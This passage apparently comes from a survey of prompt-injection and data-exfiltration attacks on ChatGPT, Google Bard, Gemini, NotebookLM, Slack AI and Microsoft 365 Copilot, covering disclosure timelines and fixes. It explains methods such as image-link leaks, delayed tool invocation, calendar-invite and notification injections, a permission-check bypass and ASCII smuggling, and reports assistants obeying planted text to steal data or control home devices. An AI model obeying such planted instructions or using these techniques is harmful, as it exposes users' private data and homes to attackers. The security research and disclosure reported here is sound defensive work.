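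OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Between the report and the fix, *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, described seven more weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported in November that OpenAI had fixed only some of them.

Later in January, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) made public how the company now decides which addresses are safe. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already seen exactly that address. If an attacker got the model to build an address from someone's private email, the crawler would not have seen it, so ChatGPT would look for another source or show the user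 a warning. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites can forward visitors elsewhere, and because frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

This answered one of Rehberger's complaints from 2023, that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the check worked. He had guessed then that it might consult Microsoft Bing's search index, which was close to the design OpenAI now described. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the new rule a significant improvement. Rehberger thinks an attacker could still leak small amounts of data through addresses that are already public, a limit OpenAI also acknowledges. He also worries that OpenAI's developers might forget to apply the rule to new features.

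By March 2026 the rule also covered the searches and page visits of Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature that ShadowLeak had exploited. OpenAI wrote that in most of the attacks it knew of, the model refused to send the data, and that the address check was for the remaining cases.

### Other ways out in 2026

The rule for addresses protects only the features that apply it. ChatGPT runs code in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from the security company Check Point, describes a hidden outbound path that a malicious prompt or GPT could use to leak a user's messages and uploaded files from that environment. OpenAI closed the path on 20 February, before Check Point published on 30 March. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use.

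OpenAI responded less readily to a report from the security company Permiso that spring. *ChatGPhish* showed that when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a hostile web page, the answer could include the attacker's links and images as if they were ChatGPT's own, which the attacker could use for phishing. Loading the images also revealed the user's IP address and when they read the answer, though Permiso did not show that an attacker could steal conversations this way.

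Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026. OpenAI marked the report as not reproducible, then marked a more detailed version as not applicable, and then classed it as a duplicate of an earlier report. OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem when Permiso published on 29 May, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*. This resembles how OpenAI handled Rehberger's reports in 2023, except that here the duplicate label implies that OpenAI already knew of the problem from someone else.

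OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT users who want stronger protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for business customers in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off live browsing, Deep Research and the loading of images from the web, among other features. This removes most of the routes by which data could leave, but it does not stop ChatGPT from following planted instructions, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out.

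Willison (2026) liked the approach because its limits are deterministic. He also concluded from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said the mode was not meant for everyone and that people at elevated risk would find the loss of features worthwhile.

Check Point also found a gap in Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page it has written by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off area that should not be able to contact outside servers without the user's consent. Pop-up windows opened from the preview could escape the sandbox, and Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply to them. In the desktop app, an attacker could use this to steal chat data without the user clicking anything, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without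 User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, seven weeks before the details were published.

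## Google Bard, NotebookLM and Gemini, 2023 to 2026: shared documents and calendar invitations

In September 2023 Google added Extensions to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Extensions let Bard search for flights, hotels and YouTube videos, and read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Drive. Anyone could put text where Bard could read it by emailing the user or sharing a document the user hadn't asked for.

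### A shared document and a script on Google's servers

Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake, who had both attacked Bing Chat earlier that year, looked for vulnerabilities in Bard with Joseph Thacker. Less than 24 hours after Extensions launched, they could steal a user's conversation, as Singh describes in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, written for the bug bounty company HackerOne.

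Rehberger first asked Bard to summarise some of his older YouTube videos, and it followed the instructions he had planted in them. It did the same with a Google Doc. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes the chain he built from this. The attacker writes instructions in a document and shares it with the victim. The victim, who has already been chatting with Bard, asks it about the document. Bard follows the planted instructions and writes a Markdown image link whose address contains the opening words of the conversation.

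Google's content security policy, a safeguard that Bing Chat had lacked that spring, stopped the browser from loading images from Rehberger's own server. But it allowed images from any address under google.com or googleusercontent.com, so he looked for a service on those domains that an outsider could control. He found Google Apps Script, which lets users write small programs that run on Google's servers. His script copied any data that arrived with an image request into a Google Doc of his own, and he could set it to accept requests from anyone, without a login.

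The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy's list of allowed addresses mistakenly included all of google.com, even though Google lets outsiders run code on some of those addresses. Superhuman made the same mistake when it allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Forms.

Bard was also worse than other chatbots at putting the stolen words in the right place, so Rehberger had to add worked examples to the planted text, and he needed ten tries.

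Rehberger reported the chain on 19 September 2023. On 19 October he asked for an update because he wanted to show the attack at the Ekoparty security conference. Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw and agreed to the talk, so the fix took at most 30 days. It was unclear what Google had changed. The policy was the same and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger suspected a new filter that kept data out of image addresses. If he was right, Apps Script was still on the list of trusted addresses, and users' protection depended on how well the filter recognised stolen data.

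### NotebookLM and AI Studio

The Bard fix did not carry over to Google's other AI products. NotebookLM, then an experiment, lets users upload files and ask questions about them. On 4 December 2023, less than seven weeks after Google confirmed the Bard fix, Rehberger reported that a hostile file could make NotebookLM leak data through an image.

Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* uses a customer list as its example. One customer has put instructions in the description field of her own profile, which requires no special access. When an employee uploads the list to NotebookLM and asks about that customer, NotebookLM displays an image whose URL contains the email address and code of the customer in the row above. In a second test, the attack took sales figures from a separate document the user had uploaded.

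Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it after 132 days. Rehberger then published the details because he considered three to four months a reasonable time to wait, and the Google Labs team contacted him. In *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2024) dates the fix to 18 April 2024, 136 days after the private report and a few days after publication.

Few fixes are tied this closely to publication. Google already had the details of the flaw, and the post made them public. A repair already under way could have produced the same dates by coincidence, but Rehberger mentions none, and the team got in touch right after the post appeared. The post also included the planted text and a link to a working demonstration file, so anyone could have copied the attack until the fix.

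Google came under public pressure over a flaw in AI Studio, its site for trying out its models, before the details were public. Rehberger had written about a data leak through images there before. In 2024 he found one again, and was unsure whether Google had accidentally undone a fix or whether his new variant had worked all along. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* demonstrates the attack on a batch of performance reviews that someone uploads for Gemini to analyse. One file contains planted instructions that make Gemini send summaries of the other reviews to the attacker, using one invisible image per file. Rehberger also extracted data with instructions that appeared in the frames of a video. AI Studio had no content security policy, although almost a year earlier Bard had one that Rehberger had to find a way around.

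Google gave Rehberger no date for a fix when he reported the flaw through its official channel. He then publicly tagged Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, on X. Kilpatrick replied on 7 August 2024 that he was on it. Within 24 hours of Rehberger's post, AI Studio displayed image tags as plain text instead of loading the images. Google acted on the public request before the attack method was public, since Rehberger published his full account only after the fix.

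The speed of both repairs suggests that they took little work. In his first report, Rehberger had recommended the obvious change to NotebookLM, which was to stop loading images from arbitrary domains. The months-long wait for that fix probably had more to do with Google's priorities than with engineering difficulty.

### Gemini's memory and delayed instructions

According to the trade publication Techzine, Google also restricted how Gemini displayed Markdown links. Techzine adds that Google took no further steps against the injections themselves because no known way to get the data out remained.

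Google generally kept Gemini from using certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a technique he calls delayed tool invocation. The planted text makes Gemini write into the conversation that it should act once the user gives a certain reply, and the attacker picks a reply that people give anyway, such as "yes". When the user gives it, the request seems to come from the user, and Gemini runs the tool.

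In early 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* applied the technique to Gemini's memory feature, which only paying subscribers had at the time. Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein containing hidden instructions and asked for a summary. Gemini ended the summary by asking whether he would like to learn more. When he said yes, it saved to memory that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When he later asked how old he was, Gemini gave the false age.

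Rehberger reported the attack to Google in December 2024. Google called it an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. That rating is defensible when the false memory is only the user's age, because the attack steals nothing, Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, and the user can look up what it has stored. Rehberger objected that the effect on an individual could still be significant, because false memories may influence later answers and decisions.

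The rating was too low for the technique itself, because an attacker can try delayed tool invocation on any tool the assistant has, not just memory. Google had known about the technique for more than a year by then. In February 2025, another group of researchers showed Google other ways to use it.

### Calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini

Anyone who knows a person's email address can add an event to their Google Calendar if that person's settings allow it. When the person asks Gemini about upcoming events, Gemini reads the event's title. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hid instructions in such titles and used them to hijack Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They also hid instructions in email subject lines.

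Google had divided Gemini into parts to contain this kind of attack. A central model plans the work and starts specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. An agent cannot start another agent, and whatever it reads stays private to it, except for the results it must pass to the central model. The results of a calendar search include event titles, so the planted title reached the only part of the system that could start other agents. Nassi and colleagues combined this with delayed tool invocation, so that the central model started another agent when the user said "thanks".

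These attacks are zero-click because users trigger them through normal use, such as asking about the week's events or thanking the assistant. Nassi and colleagues more cautiously call them "1/2-click".

Their 14 scenarios fall into five classes:

| Class of attack | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|
| Changing what Gemini says in one conversation | Abusive speech (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
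| Planting false memories | Disinformation (low) |
| Misusing the tool the user has just called | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Starting a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Opening another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

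The researchers ran 11 of these attacks, all on their own accounts. For disinformation they relied on Rehberger's memory attack, and they extrapolated phishing and the worm from attacks that had worked.

In three scenarios, a user asked Gemini about upcoming events and thanked it, and Gemini then opened the home's connected windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights.

The last class of attacks worked only on Android, where Gemini can open other apps. In one test, the phone joined a Zoom meeting that the researchers controlled and streamed video of the user. In another, Gemini opened the phone's browser at an address containing the titles of six meetings. A similar attack by email leaked the subject line of another message. None of these attacks required Gemini to display an image, so restrictions on image links did not stop them.

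#### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. They scored each scenario for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm, and took the highest of the four as its impact. For likelihood they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, which cover:

- the equipment an attacker needs
- the expertise
- how often an opportunity arises
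- the knowledge of the target
- the preparation time
- how much the victim has to do

A grid then turns impact and likelihood into a single rating.

Opening the windows was rated critical because someone could violate the resident's privacy by photographing them through the windows. The risk of burglary was rated one level lower, as severe.

The researchers rated every scenario except phishing "very likely". The attacker needs a laptop, some computing skill, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation. However, those six scores measure how easy an attack is to attempt, not how often it succeeds, and the study reports no success rates. Whether the invitation reaches the calendar also depends on settings that the researchers assume most people leave at the default.

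The study reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only ten of the 14 threats it lists, or 71%, have those ratings. The researchers rated one threat, false memories, as low risk. Their view of its harm was close to Google's, though they considered the attack very likely and Google did not.

#### What Google deployed before publication

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days, met them online in March, and sent a statement for the paper on 26 June. By the time the study came out in August, Google had put several defences in place for all users. Gemini asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as controlling a device or working across apps. Google had also improved its detection of unsafe links and its injection classifiers, as part of the layered defences it described publicly in June. It tested the defences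 by rerunning the researchers' attacks with many variations. The researchers received a bug bounty, according to Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites*.

Google's statement calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working on the live product. Google also writes that, "in preparation for the coordinated disclosure", it sped up defences it was already building, which means it would have built at least some of them anyway. Few vendors say so openly that a coming publication affected their schedule.

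Google had heard about delayed tool invocation by late 2023, and a year later it rated the use of the technique in the memory report as low risk. After researchers used it to open windows and turn on a camera, several teams worked on the problem as a high priority. The better demonstration probably influenced the response at least as much as the publication date did.

### Phone notifications and the test of Google's repairs

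The study also estimated that the remaining risk would be very low to medium if a vendor adopted a full set of defences. It assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of GPUs, great expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, who co-wrote the study, reported a way around Google's new defences that he had found by trial and error from the outside. Google's defences were not identical to the set in the study, so his finding doesn't refute the estimate outright, but it makes the assumptions look optimistic.

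On Android, Gemini can read a user's notifications aloud, including messages from WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair found that Gemini followed instructions in these notifications, so anyone who could message the victim could plant instructions there.

This let him fake messages even without any tools. Gemini would announce a message that nobody had sent and attribute it to a real contact, whose name it took from other notifications. People tend to have notifications read to them when they can't look at the phone, such as when driving, so they would have little reason to doubt what they heard.

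Getting Gemini to run tools was harder because Google had blocked delayed tool invocation, and Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old version. From these failures, he inferred that a new safeguard probably compared a user's "yes" with Gemini's last message to see whether it made sense as permission. He therefore planted text that made Gemini ask a harmless question along with a request for permission that the user would not hear or understand. When the user said yes to the harmless question, the safeguard accepted the answer as permission.

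The safeguard relied on the user having taken in everything Gemini put into the conversation, which is reasonable to assume of someone reading a screen but not of someone listening to a voice assistant.

Once past the check, Yair could again control windows, boilers and lights and start a Zoom stream. He could also make Gemini save a false memory and schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages, both of which had failed during the calendar research. The earlier memory failure is puzzling because Rehberger had planted false memories with the same delayed technique. Google may have tightened the memory feature after his report despite the low rating, though neither researcher confirms this. Memories belong to the user's account, so one message to a phone could affect Gemini on the user's other devices.

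Google treated the report as a high priority. On 14 November 2025, 89 days after receiving it, the company confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach waited until June 2026 to publish. It lists no CVE for the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in the wild, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fix is server-side, and users can also remove this source of risk by turning off Gemini's access to notifications.

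A differently worded message might still get past the classifier, and SafeBreach does not mention any change to the permission check that Yair fooled. Yair expects such defences to keep failing under the current design because an attacker only has to look legitimate enough.

### Search histories, server logs and company files

An attacker can plant instructions in a website's logs without sending the victim anything, because the logs record some details that a visitor's browser supplies. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes this attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for Google's cloud customers. If an administrator later asked the assistant about the logs, its answer could include a phishing link. Tenable reported this in December 2024, and by 5 March 2025 Google had stopped log summaries from displaying clickable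 links.

Attacks on developer tools can do more than deliver a phishing link. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that used text planted in a public GitHub issue, along with further weaknesses in one of Google's coding tools, to gain editing rights over a Google Cloud project.

Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) describes an attack through users' Google search history, which Gemini used to tailor its answers. A hostile web page could secretly add searches to a visitor's history, and Gemini later followed the text of those searches as instructions. It could then offer the user a link that, when clicked, sent their location or saved personal details to the attacker.

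Tenable's log of its dealings with Google is unusually detailed. Tenable reported the flaw on 4 April 2025. Google classed it as an abuse risk, much as it had classed Rehberger's memory attack, but paid a bounty within a week. For nearly three months, Tenable kept asking for updates and got few. In July, as the planned publication date arrived, Google asked for postponements, first of 48 hours and eventually until 25 July, because it had "very active mitigation work" under way. Tenable agreed. By 25 July, 112 days after the report, Google had withdrawn the vulnerable model. The requests suggest that Google gave the work more attention because of the deadline, though nobody outside the company can say when it would have finished otherwise.

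Google handled a related report faster. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how planted text made Gemini open a web address containing the user's saved details. Google had already restricted images and links in Gemini's answers, but not the pages Gemini itself opened. The ShadowLeak chain exploited the same gap in OpenAI's Deep Research in summer 2025. Tenable reported the Gemini flaw on 16 April 2025, and Google fixed it on 18 June by preventing planted instructions from sending data out through the browsing tool. Tenable later presented its three findings together as the "Gemini Trifecta", which the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) covered on 30 September.

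The image leak from 2023 also reappeared in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, in a chain that the security company Noma called GeminiJack. The attacker sends an employee an email or calendar invitation, or shares a document with them. When the employee runs a routine search, retrieval-augmented generation adds the attacker's text to the model's input. Gemini then runs a second search for whatever the attacker wants, such as emails from the sales department, and leaks the results through an image link. GeminiJack could search a company's emails, calendars and documents, whereas the Bard chain had leaked the user's chat with the assistant.

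Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, on the day it found it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google resolved it by November, and Noma published in December. Noma wrote in its blog post that the fix addresses the core confusion between instructions and content. But in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, its research lead, Sasi Levi, acknowledged that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what had changed. The blog post's claim is therefore hard to rely on, since Google may have changed how Gemini Enterprise handles retrieved text or may only have blocked this particular attack.

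In January 2026 the security company Miggo published an exploit chain that used calendar events both to deliver instructions to Gemini and to extract the victim's data. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that the attacker planted instructions in the description of an invitation. Gemini read the description when the victim asked an ordinary question about their schedule. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Gemini then created a new event containing a summary of the victim's private meetings, exposing them to the attacker. Google had mitigated the flaw before Miggo published.

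A content security policy would not have stopped this leak, because the data never left Google's service. Google also can't close this route the way it closed the image leak in AI Studio, because users want Gemini to create calendar events. It has to distinguish the events users asked for from those a stranger asked for.

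## Slack AI, 2024: a public channel that exposed private ones

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed how an employee could use Slack AI to steal secrets from private channels that the employee couldn't open. Slack AI was a paid add-on to Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, that summarised conversations and answered questions from a company's messages. This is the best-known attack on Slack AI, and the attacker was a colleague of the victim rather than a stranger who shared a document or sent an invitation, as in most of the Google cases.

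### What Slack AI could read

Slack AI uses retrieval-augmented generation. In an engineering post about the design, Slack explains that the search runs with the permissions of the person asking, so it returns only messages that person could find with Slack's ordinary search. Only that person sees the answer. The language model runs inside infrastructure that Slack controls, and the model's developer has no access to customers' data.

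Those permissions let members of a company's Slack workspace search and read all its public channels, including ones they haven't joined. So when an employee asked Slack AI a question, the search could return her private messages along with a message from a public channel she had never heard of. Slack AI put both into the same model input.

### The stolen key and the fake login

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrates two attacks. In the first, a developer has saved an API key (a secret code that lets a program use an online service) in a private channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody, and posts a message containing instructions for Slack AI.

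Later the developer asks Slack AI for her key. The search finds both her note and the attacker's message, and the model follows the instructions in the message. The developer sees what looks like a loading error, with a link to log in again. The link leads to the attacker's server, and the model has put her key in the link's URL. If she clicks, the attacker can read the key in the server's logs.

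This is a one-click attack. The attacker needs an account in the workspace and a public channel to post in, but doesn't need to know the key, because the model copies it into the link. The victim has to ask a question close enough to the planted message for the search to return that message, and then click the link. PromptArmor thought Slack AI was highly likely to follow such instructions but gave no success rate.

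Slack's access rules worked but gave no protection, because the developer was allowed to read both messages. Slack AI then displayed a working link to an outside server, and the link's URL contained private data.

The second attack is phishing. The planted message mentions someone the victim works with, such as a manager. When the victim asks Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, the answer contains a link to the attacker's site. This link carries no stolen data, so the attacker would have to get something from the victim on the site itself. PromptArmor noted that an attacker could target a particular executive by naming the executive's manager or a close subordinate.

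PromptArmor also suggested that an attacker might be able to steal any secret without referring to it specifically. Its evidence was that the developer's question had also brought up other messages about API keys. That shows the search was loose, but not that one vague message could collect every kind of secret. In the demonstration, the planted message named the same service as the developer's question. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, made a more modest claim. He called the key just an example and thought the bigger risk was that attackers had many chances to plant text that would pull other private details into a link.

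### Why the attack was hard to trace

Slack AI cites the messages behind an answer, and an employee who distrusted the login link might have checked those citations. In the key theft, the only citation pointed to her own private channel. PromptArmor considered the omission a fault in itself, because Slack AI was supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer.

The phishing answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, though it shows only these two examples.

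Searching by hand would not have helped much either, because the planted message was not on the first page of results for the developer's question, and she might have had to scroll through several pages to find it. The channel was public, but colleagues would see it only if they looked for it, and large companies have many channels that nobody keeps track of. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* points out that posting in public still carried some risk for the attacker, since anyone in the workspace could have come across the message.

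To protect privacy, Slack does not store search answers on disk, which would also have made a later investigation harder. Once the developer closed the false error message, Slack would have had no saved copy for an investigator to compare with the attacker's post. The post would remain until someone deleted it, and the employer's network records might show the click.

### Uploaded files

Until 14 August 2024, Slack AI answered only from messages. On that day, Slack let it also use files from channels and direct messages, including files in connected services such as Google Drive.

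PromptArmor had finished its tests by then, so its claims about files are inferences. It described an employee who downloads a PDF containing hidden instructions, perhaps in white text, and uploads it to Slack. Slack AI might then follow those instructions as it had followed the planted message, and the attacker would not need an account in the workspace. PromptArmor called this attack highly likely to work.

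The inference is reasonable because Slack AI would add a file's text to the model's input much as it adds a message, and hidden text in documents had already worked against other assistants. But nobody had shown that Slack AI extracted white text from a PDF, or that its search would rank such a file high enough to use. SC Media asked Salesforce about injection through files and got no answer.

PromptArmor advised administrators to restrict Slack AI's access to files until Slack had dealt with the problem. Slack offered three settings. The default included all files, the second excluded linked files such as those in Google Drive, and the third excluded all files. Only the third would have stopped the PDF attack, because the second still included files that employees uploaded.

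None of these measures would have stopped the attacks PromptArmor demonstrated, which used ordinary messages. To prevent those, a company would have had to turn off Slack AI. Administrators could do this, but PromptArmor did not suggest it in its post.

### Six days in August

PromptArmor reported its findings to Slack on 14 August, the day the file feature arrived. Slack asked for more information on 15 August. PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots the same day, and told Slack that it intended to publish because of the severity of the problem and the change to files. Slack asked another question on 16 August, and PromptArmor replied with clarifications.

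On Monday 19 August Slack wrote that it had reviewed the material and found the evidence insufficient. It argued that the information PromptArmor asked for in the first video came from a public channel, as the reference under the answer showed. All members can search public channels they have not joined, which Slack called "intended behavior." PromptArmor published its report the next day, and Slack announced a patch on 21 August.

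PromptArmor and Slack agreed that Slack AI should search public channels. PromptArmor objected that anyone could post a message that took control of an answer containing someone else's private data. Slack had answered a different complaint, that Slack AI showed people messages they should not see.

The faulty citations may have added to the confusion. Slack used the reference under the answer to work out where the information came from, and PromptArmor had found that these references could leave out a message that shaped the answer.

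Willison took Slack's reply as a sign that the company did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. PromptArmor was kinder, praising the security team for responding promptly and trying to understand the issue. It blamed the difficulty on how new and widely misunderstood prompt injection was.

PromptArmor calls its approach responsible disclosure, but it was not coordinated disclosure in the usual sense, because PromptArmor published without a fix or an agreed date. It also gave Slack only six days, while Johann Rehberger had given Google more than four months in the NotebookLM case. But once Slack had rejected the evidence, PromptArmor had no promised repair to wait for, and Slack had just given its assistant many more documents to read.

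PromptArmor said it published so that customers could change their settings to reduce their exposure. That is a good reason to warn them about files, but a weaker reason to publish the full text of an attack that the file settings would not stop. PromptArmor also sells a service that monitors the AI products companies buy, so it had a commercial interest in the publicity.

### How serious was it?

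PromptArmor argued that an attacker could steal anything a user put in a private channel. It noted that companies including Disney, Uber and Twitter had already suffered leaks through Slack, and said Slack AI made the insider threat much worse because an insider no longer needed access to private data to steal it.

Slack (2024) described a much smaller problem. It wrote that in "very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an existing account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data". In a fuller statement printed in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack described this as tricking another user into sharing sensitive data through a phishing link.

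Slack correctly described the conditions for the attack. An outsider would first have to get into the workspace to carry out the demonstrated version, and the attacker then had to wait for someone to ask the right question and click a link. A well-run company can also trace an account to a person, which should deter some employees from trying the attack.

However, "phishing" describes the second demonstration better than the first. A phishing victim normally has to type in a password or another secret, but the developer in the first demonstration only had to click, because Slack AI had already put the key in the link. She could have noticed the strange address by hovering over the link, but the link came from her employer's own software in answer to a question she had just asked.

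The requirement for an account also protects a small team better than a company with thousands of members. In a large workspace, the attacker could be any member, or someone who has stolen a single employee's login. One message was enough to threaten every other member. Planted text stays inactive in stored data until a related question brings it into the model's input, which Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence. A message about a widely used service could therefore catch several people over months, with no further work by the attacker.

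PromptArmor's "anything" overstates what it demonstrated, which was the theft of one key that the victim had asked for by name. But Slack's description omits that the attacker could obtain data from a channel closed to them, which made the case unusual. *SecAlign* (2024), a paper on defending models against prompt injection, focused on this point when it used the case to show why such defences matter. The paper appeared in October and described the attack as working in the current Slack AI, although Slack had announced its patch in August.

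### The patch

Slack says it deployed the patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published. SC Media dates it to 21 August, when Slack made its announcement. Either way, Slack patched the flaw within two days of telling PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient, even faster than Google fixed NotebookLM after Rehberger's post.

In its first announcement, a blog post on 20 August, Slack said it started an investigation when it "became aware of the report". The post does not name PromptArmor or mention that the firm had been sending Slack evidence since 14 August. Slack did not directly confirm to SC Media that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor described, but the date and the description of the attack leave little doubt that the post refers to the same flaw.

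Slack did not disclose what the patch changed. It could have blocked links to outside sites, kept private data out of link addresses or filtered instructions out of messages. The level of protection would vary greatly with the choice, since blocking outside links is a deterministic defence and filtering is only a probabilistic one. Customers also did not learn whether the patch covered instructions in files, so administrators who had excluded files on PromptArmor's advice had little basis for deciding whether to include them again.

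Slack said it had no evidence "at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data. It told ITPro that it would notify affected parties without undue delay if it learned of any. Slack did not explain what it had checked or how far back it had looked. It could have searched public channels for messages resembling the published one, but Slack AI's answers were gone, and a click would have sent a request from the victim's browser to the attacker's server.

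Slack described its defences in more detail in *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), which lists URL filtering against phishing, checks on the model's output, and "context engineering" against prompt injection. It does not explain "context engineering" further. URL filtering is the most relevant to PromptArmor's attack, because both demonstrations ended with a link to the attacker's site. Slack does not connect any of these measures with the August 2024 patch.

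Slack also has real-time filters that analyse users' queries for attacks. These seem less useful here, since the developer's question was harmless and the hostile text was in a colleague's message. Administrators can turn these filters off, but Slack's other protections stay on.

The search still works on the principle that Slack defended in 2024. According to Slack's 2026 help pages, AI answers can draw on public channels and on the private channels and direct messages the user belongs to. Companies can now limit this further. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels canvases and lists* describes a setting that lets people with the right permission restrict AI use in a single channel. A company could use it on channels where staff keep passwords and keys, but it would have to know which channels those are.

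## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 and 2025: ASCII smuggling and EchoLeak

Microsoft builds its 365 Copilot assistant into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation to search her mailbox, files, chats and the company's internal sites for relevant passages. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can put text where it will search by emailing an employee. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Pavan Reddy and Aditya Gujral of George Washington University, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

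### Invisible characters in a link

Early in 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in a Word document could make Copilot act like a scammer. He was not surprised by this, since nobody had a fix for prompt injection, but he was surprised that planted text could also make Copilot search for more emails and documents without asking the user.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the exploit chain he built on this. The attacker emails the victim or shares a document with them. When the victim asks Copilot about it, Copilot follows the planted instructions and searches for whatever the attacker wants. In separate demonstrations, it found the codes Slack sends to confirm a login and sales figures. By contrast, the Bing Chat leak of 2023 could take only what was already on the open page or in the conversation.

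Rehberger still needed a way to send the data out. Microsoft had closed the image route in Bing Chat after his earlier report, so he hid the data in a link. Unicode includes tag characters that mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of the older ASCII standard but don't show up on screen. Hiding text with these characters is called ASCII smuggling.

Copilot wrote the stolen message in tag characters inside a link's address. The victim saw a short, harmless-looking link and a reminder to click it for details. A click sent the whole address to the attacker's server, and the attacker could then decode the hidden message. To help Copilot write the tag characters correctly, Rehberger put a worked example in the planted text, as he had done with Bard.

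The attack required one click from the user, and hiding the data made that click more likely. In the Slack AI attack, which PromptArmor published the same month, anyone who hovered over the link could see the stolen key. Hovering over Rehberger's link also showed that something was wrong, but it didn't reveal the hidden data.

Rehberger advised Microsoft to stop displaying tag characters, and ideally clickable links too. He also wanted Copilot to stop running searches by itself, because planted text could trigger searches that collect private data.

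#### A low-severity report

Rehberger's first report, on 17 January 2024, covered only the invisible characters. Microsoft closed it the next day as low severity. He replied that the rating would be wrong if the characters were part of an exploit chain, and got no answer. On 10 February he sent a full chain that stole sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later.

A vendor that rates each weakness in an exploit chain separately will tend to underrate all of them. The low rating was understandable, because invisible characters can't leak data on their own.

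On 8 April Rehberger told Microsoft he planned to present the attack at the HackSpaceCon conference. The next day Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and he left the attack out of his talk. In mid-May Microsoft was still working on the fix. By 2 July, 143 days after he reported the full chain, his attacks no longer worked. The planned talk seems to have prompted Microsoft to name a date, but it probably didn't speed up the repair.

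Microsoft reviewed a draft of Rehberger's post and raised no concerns. He presented the chain at the HITCON CMT conference on 24 August and published the post two days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*.

Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links some months earlier, but it still followed planted instructions. He asked Microsoft for details of what it had changed, so that other developers could learn from them, but Microsoft did not answer.

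Like Rehberger, Michael Bargury made Copilot leak data through an email that summer. In his demonstration at the DEF CON security conference, which Willison points to in *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the theft began when the user asked Copilot to summarise an email containing hidden text.

### EchoLeak: an email that reads like office mail

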